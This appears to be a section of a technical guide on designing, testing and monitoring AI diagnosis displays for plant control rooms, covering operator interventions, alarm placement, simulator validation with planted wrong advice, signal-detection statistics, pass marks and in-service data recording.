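Operators sometimes need to overrule a system for a few minutes without shutting it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls this an intervention and gives the example of emergency-braking systems in trucks. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system for a preset time would avoid this.

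Herrmann wants an intervention to be quick to start, end and, where possible, undo. For instance, an operator with a spare pump ready might temporarily raise the threshold for a pump warning to see whether the prediction was right. The interface should show who has control before, during and after the intervention, and keep a record so that the organisation can change a system that people repeatedly overrule.

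These requirements come from theory and examples, not experiments, and Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. Automatic resumption needs care in a plant, whereas a truck is usually safer with its braking system on. If the operator has suspended an agent because a crew is working on the nitrogen line, the agent could endanger the crew by resuming after ten minutes. The display should count down and ask the operator to confirm before the agent resumes. If nobody answers, the plant should stay in whichever mode is safer for that equipment.

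ONR calls the return of control *handback* and expects operators to know when it is safe and what will happen next. A system that resumes before it has enough valid data might trip immediately.

### What may interrupt and what should wait

ONR distinguishes alarms, which need a response, from warnings, which tell operators that a value is approaching a limit or that an action could be hazardous. Alerts give important information that needs no action. It wants warnings and alerts kept apart from alarms where this is reasonably practical. A designer can place AI content by the same logic:

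| Content | Where it appears | Does it interrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of a current alarm | Fixed space beside the equipment on the plant diagram | No, because the alarm already has |
| Probable new fault with a defined response | Alarm list, ranked with the other alarms | Yes |
| Possible fault | Separate list for review each shift | No |
| Pump repair due within two weeks | Maintenance list | No |
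| Request to take over or confirm an action | Fixed takeover panel, with a sound | Yes |
| Long explanation or past cases | Behind a click | No |

Explanations should not hide the plant's most important readings. ONR considers it good practice to keep these permanently visible in a fixed place, so that operators can recognise the state of the plant from the pattern of lit and unlit indicators.

AI content also needs its own mark, the same on every screen. The formaldehyde simulation used red, orange and yellow to rank alarms, and purple for the button that accepted an AI suggestion. Adding the letters "AI" would help operators who can't easily distinguish the colours. The mark should show where a message came from without making it look more urgent or more reliable than an ordinary reading.

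When the model fails, the display can look the same as when the plant is healthy, because no warnings appear in either case. The display therefore needs a small status line, such as "AI monitoring on. Last data 14:01." If the flow data stop at 14:02, the software should replace the old diagnosis with "AI diagnosis unavailable since 14:02: no flow data. Use low-pressure procedure." This message needs no sound if the model only advises and the conventional alarms still work.

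If the model is controlling equipment, the failure should sound an alarm, and a standard controller should hold a safe setting while the operator takes over. The message has to name whatever is now in control: "AI control of feed lost. Standard controller holding 60%." Once the readings have been valid again for several minutes, the display can offer to return control to the model, but the operator should decide when to accept.

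## Testing the display with operators and monitoring it in service

A plant should test the finished display on a simulator with its own operators before installing it, and keep measuring once the display is in use.

The nuclear industry has a detailed method for the simulator stage. The US regulator (NRC) set it out in its 2012 review model, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to that model in the NRC's revised guidance. According to the NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, the tests are meant to support a defensible inference about how the complete system will perform.

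### Choosing the operators and the scenarios

The NRC wants participants who represent the display's users, such as licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers. The plant should exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews with a reputation for being good. The testers should not have worked on the design either.

Participants train until their performance stops changing from one trial to the next, but they don't practise the test scenarios. The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays the test doesn't need, because neighbouring screens affect how people use the one under test.

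A supplier's demonstration will usually feature familiar faults that are resolved successfully. The NRC warns against filling a test with these, or with scenarios chosen because they are easy to run. It asks for tests that include heavy workload, a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period, conditions that cause fatigue, such as night shifts, and faults that the procedures don't fully cover. In its example, a tube ruptures in a reactor's steam generator while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak are out of order. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so a diagnosis aid could easily get the fault wrong too.

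People also behave differently in a test. According to the NRC, they may try harder because someone is watching, or try to produce the result they think the testers want. A standard briefing helps, and it shouldn't mention that some of the advice will be deliberately wrong. Operators need to know only what they would know on shift about the aid's reliability.

### Several kinds of wrong advice

A test in which every error is of the same kind shows only whether operators can catch that kind. For the nitrogen diagnosis, the plant could use these:

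| Wrong advice | Where the operator could find the error |
|---|---|
| "Supply failure" while the supply-line gauge reads normal | In the opening layer |
| "Supply failure" after a crew has isolated the line | In the shift log or by asking the crew |
| "Supply failure" because the flow sensor is stuck at zero | On an independent instrument |
| Correct diagnosis, but the backup it recommends is under maintenance | On the maintenance list |
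| One correct diagnosis that misses a second fault | In the alarm list |
| Confident diagnosis during a hard frost | In the warning about the operating domain |

The plant should count the results for each kind separately. If operators catch nearly all the errors in the first row and none in the second, an average of 50% would not show that they miss every error in the second row.

Some correct recommendations should also come with a flawed reason. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid miscalculated on 10% of the trials where its advice was right. Without such cases, participants could have rejected the advice whenever they spotted any mistake, and would have looked better at judging it than they were.

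### Comparing three conditions

Each operator should handle similar faults with no AI, with the AI's advice alone, and with the advice plus its explanation. Comparing the last two conditions shows what the explanation adds. Comparing them with the first shows whether the operators would have been better off without the aid.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a formula that makes the need for the no-AI condition clear. If operators alone are right with probability *p*ₕ and the AI with probability *p*ₐ, together they are right with probability

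*p*ₕ*p*ₐ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*h*

Here *h* is the share of right advice that operators take when they would have been wrong alone, and *f* the share of wrong advice they take when they would have been right. Suppose operators alone are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, *h* is 80% and *f* is 50%. In every 100 faults, the advice then corrects about 20 mistakes and causes about five. Operators reach 85%, well above what they manage alone, but without the no-AI condition nobody would know about the five faults that they would have diagnosed correctly by themselves. (The formula assumes that operators and AI make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both struggle with the same faults.)

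Testers could instead record each operator's diagnosis before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance this way, counting how often people change their decisions. But recording a diagnosis first makes people less likely to accept the advice, so the test would follow a procedure that the control room won't use for urgent faults. Having operators diagnose separate faults without AI avoids this problem.

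The order of conditions should vary between operators, since practice and tiredness would otherwise favour one display. When there are only a dozen operators, the NRC prefers deliberate balancing to random assignment, because chance evens out these effects only in large groups.

### Why ratings can't show that a display is safe

Asking operators whether they trust the display, like it and would use it is much easier than testing whether they catch errors. Their answers can reveal irritating features, but they don't measure error detection.

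In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report an experiment in which 29 novices followed emergency procedures in a simulated nuclear control room, helped by automation that sometimes failed. Participants' trust ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.09 to 0.26, depending on the task and workload) and with how often they approved the automation's recommendations (−0.15 to 0.26). A sample of 29 could have missed a moderate relationship, but a plant would need a strong one to replace a test with a questionnaire.

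Ratings can also improve when safety doesn't. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the more transparent display raised trust and usability ratings, but participants still missed about as many errors as before.

Acceptance rates are no better. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that even the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide a change in how much evidence people want before they decide. Testers can detect such a change only if they know which advice was right.

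### Measuring awareness, workload and time

To measure situation awareness, testers can pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask the operators questions whose answers the simulator has recorded, such as "Is the tank pressure rising or falling?", "Which equipment has failed?" and "What will the pressure be in two minutes?" These questions test perception, comprehension and projection, respectively.

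However, questions can prompt operators to check things they would otherwise miss. An operator who has just had to recall the supply-line gauge reading is more likely to check it against the next diagnosis. The testers should therefore ask about several parts of the plant, and use separate runs to measure how many wrong diagnoses operators catch. They can also test attention without pausing the run by adding a second fault elsewhere, such as a slowly drifting absorber level. This would reveal whether the display draws operators' attention away from the process, as displays about an automated agent did with nuclear crews.

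The usual questionnaire for workload is NASA-TLX, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In the experiment by Watkins and colleagues, participants reported a low workload, averaging about 17 out of 100, but were right only 58% of the time on a side task of monitoring a gauge. They may have been bored rather than comfortable, so a plant should measure performance on a side task as well as asking for ratings.

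Brain and heart recordings are harder to interpret, and most plants could leave them out. In the same experiment, blood oxygen in the front of the brain suggested that detecting changes was the most demanding task, while electrical activity and heart rate suggested the opposite.

The plant should measure decision time from when the output appears to when the operator acts. The average matters less than the share of operators who act before the deadline, which is two minutes for the nitrogen fault. The plant should also time right and wrong decisions separately. The 2024 vehicle experiment reported times only for correct decisions, so readers can't tell whether people rushed the wrong ones. The plant should also record how long operators spend finding and opening screens, as a separate measure, because a good explanation may still take too long to reach.

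### Sensitivity and bias in a worked example

With the right answers known, the testers can separate operators' ability to judge advice from their general readiness to accept it:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

*H* is the hit rate, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that operators accept, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate. *d′* is therefore the same sensitivity measure as before. The bias *c* is zero when operators accept right advice at the same rate as they reject wrong advice, and negative when they lean towards accepting.

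In an invented trial, operators receive 170 right and 30 wrong recommendations with each display. Two different explanations compete with advice alone. The last column assumes that accepting a wrong diagnosis does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which counts as one unit:

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* | *c* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 160 | 12 | 1.31 | −0.91 | 100 |
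| Explanation A | 166 | 12 | 1.73 | −1.12 | 94 |
| Explanation B | 160 | 18 | 1.82 | −0.66 | 70 |

As in the vehicle experiments, Explanation A raises operators' sensitivity (*d′*) without helping them catch any more errors. Explanation B has nearly the same *d′* but prevents six dangerous mistakes. Reporting only *d′* would make the two look almost equally good.

Whether a given bias is harmful depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formula for the best threshold. In the terms used here, and assuming normal curves of equal width, the best bias is

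*c** = ln[(30/170) × (*W*/*R*)] / *d′*

where *W* is the cost of accepting a wrong diagnosis and *R* that of rejecting a right one. With advice alone and equal costs, *c** is −1.32, so operators at −0.91 would actually be a little too reluctant to accept. If *W* is five times *R*, *c** is −0.10 and they are far too ready. At that bias they would reject about 21 of the 30 wrong recommendations but also about 38 of the right ones, and the harm would fall from 100 units to about 83. Explanation B does better than that without making operators reject any more right advice.

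The best bias can also vary with conditions. *Beyond AI advice* finds that a tendency to accept helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. A tendency that helps operators in summer could do harm in winter if the nitrogen aid is right only half the time in a frost.

An operator who rejects every wrong recommendation has an *F* of zero, which makes *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong recommendations accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong recommendations. With eight wrong cases, *F* becomes 0.5/9, or about 6%, so the correction partly determines the result. It is better to estimate *d′* from many cases and report the two rates beside it.

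### Finding enough wrong cases

In the trial, operators given advice alone rejected 12 of 30 wrong recommendations. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 25% to 58%, so the result is compatible with operators catching a quarter of errors or more than half. The 170 right recommendations do not narrow this interval.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%, a trial needs about 97 wrong recommendations per display. Twelve operators who each receive eight would supply 96. But eight decisions by one person provide less information than eight by different people, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. If decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the 96 provide only as much information as about 56 independent decisions. Having each operator use both displays, and comparing their results on the two,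 recovers some of the lost information.

The length of the test then becomes a problem. If a third of the AI's advice is wrong, each operator must work through 24 faults on each of the two displays to see eight errors per display. Another 12 faults without AI bring the total to 60 per operator, which takes ten hours at ten minutes per fault. At the in-service error rate of 15%, seeing the same number of errors would take about 20 hours.

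Raising the error rate in a trial saves time but probably makes operators more suspicious than they would be on shift, so they catch more errors. Starting with a long run of correct advice and then introducing one error partly solves this. It comes closest to normal work, but each operator can provide only one such first error. If five of 12 operators catch it, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 68%. That is too wide for a pass mark, although a much lower rate than in the rest of the trial would be a warning.

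Students are easier to recruit than operators and can reveal confusing wording early. They can't replace operators in the final test because they don't know how a failed controller behaves or that maintenance crews sometimes isolate lines. They also lack the habits and confidence that years of correct advice can produce, so the direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict.

A new display may look safer than it is because operators are not yet used to it. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the moderate trust they observed in their experiment was partly due to participants' unfamiliarity with the system, and that overtrust could become more of a problem as users gain experience. A plant should therefore repeat a smaller version of the test, with new faults, after perhaps six months of use.

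### Setting the pass marks in advance

The NRC distinguishes measures that decide whether a design passes from those that only help explain the result. Each pass mark needs a stated basis, such as an engineering requirement or the performance of an existing system. Writing down the measures and pass marks before the trial prevents a supplier from choosing whichever measure improved.

For the nitrogen display, the criteria might be:

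| Measure | Pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wrong advice rejected, where the operator has contrary evidence | Lower end of the 95% interval above 70% | Plant's safety analysis |
| Right advice accepted | At most 3 percentage points lower than with advice alone | Existing display |
| Correct action started within two minutes | At least 95% of runs | Time until shutdown |
| Unrelated second faults noticed | No worse than without AI, within a margin set beforehand | Existing control room |
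| Trust, satisfaction and workload ratings | None; used to explain the other results | – |

If five of each operator's eight errors are dangerous and detectable, the test has 60 such errors in total. Operators would have to reject at least 49 of them, or 82%, for the interval to stay above 70%. The 12-point margin allows for chance, and the statistician should ask for a larger one if results vary widely between operators. The NRC also wants a margin, because performance may vary more in service than in the test.

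A display has to meet every criterion, because operators accepting more correct advice can't make up for missed errors. If a display fails, the designers can change it and test it again with different operators and faults. If they repeated the same trial until a display passed by chance, they would eventually approve a bad one.

The trial report should also list what the simulator left out, such as the conflict between production and safety, which is the NRC's example. An operator on shift may expect to have to justify shutting down the plant, and that pressure is missing in a simulator.

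### What to record in service

After installation, the right answers are no longer set in advance, so the plant has to collect them. Under EASA's objective EXP-09, the developer should provide the means to record and later retrieve the data that explain how the system behaved and how the end user interacted with it. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates.

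EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The organisation operating the system uses it to monitor whether operations are safe. The developer uses it to look for unexpected behaviour, including *drift*, a change in the inputs from the conditions assumed in the design. Accident investigators use it to reconstruct what happened. Airlines already have a model for the first use in flight data monitoring, which is mandatory for some large aeroplanes. EASA suggests using it to evaluate how crews use an AI system.

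For each nitrogen diagnosis, the plant would need to store:

- the model version, its inputs and any warning about data, confidence or operating domain
- the exact message and explanation on the screen, with times
- the layers the operator opened, and what they did and when
- the cause that maintenance eventually confirmed

Recording the exact message matters because a later version of the software may generate a different explanation from the same readings. EASA notes that a separate recorder is often preferable to one inside the AI system. A separate recorder would keep working if the AI crashed.

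For diagnoses that nobody disputed, the random checks already set up to prevent overtrust can supply the cause.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. In the invented plant it is 29 of 200, or 14.5%. Suppose it falls to 16 of 200, or 8%. Both of these explanations fit:

| | The aid improved | The operators stopped checking |
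|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 190 | 170 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 30 |
| Right ones rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 94% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 20% |

Only the confirmed causes distinguish the two. A low rate may also mean that operators reached the same diagnosis independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that a case can't show reliance if the person's own decision already agreed with the advice.

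Other trends help to narrow down the cause:

| Trend | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept faster and open the gauge trend less often | Overreliance | They have learned the display |
| Operators reverse more actions soon after accepting advice | Overreliance | More faults change as they develop |
| Maintenance confirms more of the diagnoses that operators rejected | Disuse | The aid has improved, and operators have not caught up |
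| Operators mute the aid or act before reading it | Disuse | The advice arrives too late to be useful |
| Inputs move away from the training data | The aid is getting worse | A new sensor uses a different scale |

One month of data is too little to judge most of these measures. With only 30 wrong recommendations, the share that operators correctly reject could appear to halve by chance. After six months at the same rate, operators would have rejected 72 of 180 wrong recommendations (40%), with a 95% confidence interval of 33–47%. The plant should not wait that long to investigate serious cases, and should review every accepted error that could have led to a shutdown or worse. Simulator sessions with planted errors add evidence when real errors are rare.

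### Retesting after a model update

An update can introduce errors that are new to operators even when the screen looks the same and accuracy has not fallen, and a supplier may call such an update minor. Suppose the old and new versions are tested on the same 200 recorded faults and each gets 30 wrong, but only ten of those errors are shared. Accuracy is still 85%, but operators now face 20 errors they have never seen, including some on faults where they have learned to trust the aid.

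The NRC expects a new validation when a modification may change operators' tasks or workload, or may affect displays and procedures in ways that make performance worse. It may not be necessary for minor changes with little effect on workload or the likelihood of error. For a learned model, the plant can apply this by replaying recorded faults through both versions before installation:

| Change | What to repeat |
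|---|---|
| Same outputs, confidence and explanations on every recorded fault | The replay only |
| Different errors or confidence, same display | Calibration and faithfulness tests, then a short simulator trial that includes the new errors |
| New wording, layout or confidence bands | Simulator comparison of the old and new displays |
| New type of output, wider operating domain or power to act | The full trial |

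When a layout changes, the NRC also wants the test to cover habits that operators carry over from the old display. If the "Accept" button moves to where "Show reasons" used to be, an experienced operator may make a mistake that a newcomer would not. If some workstations still have the old version, the trial should include operators switching between the two.
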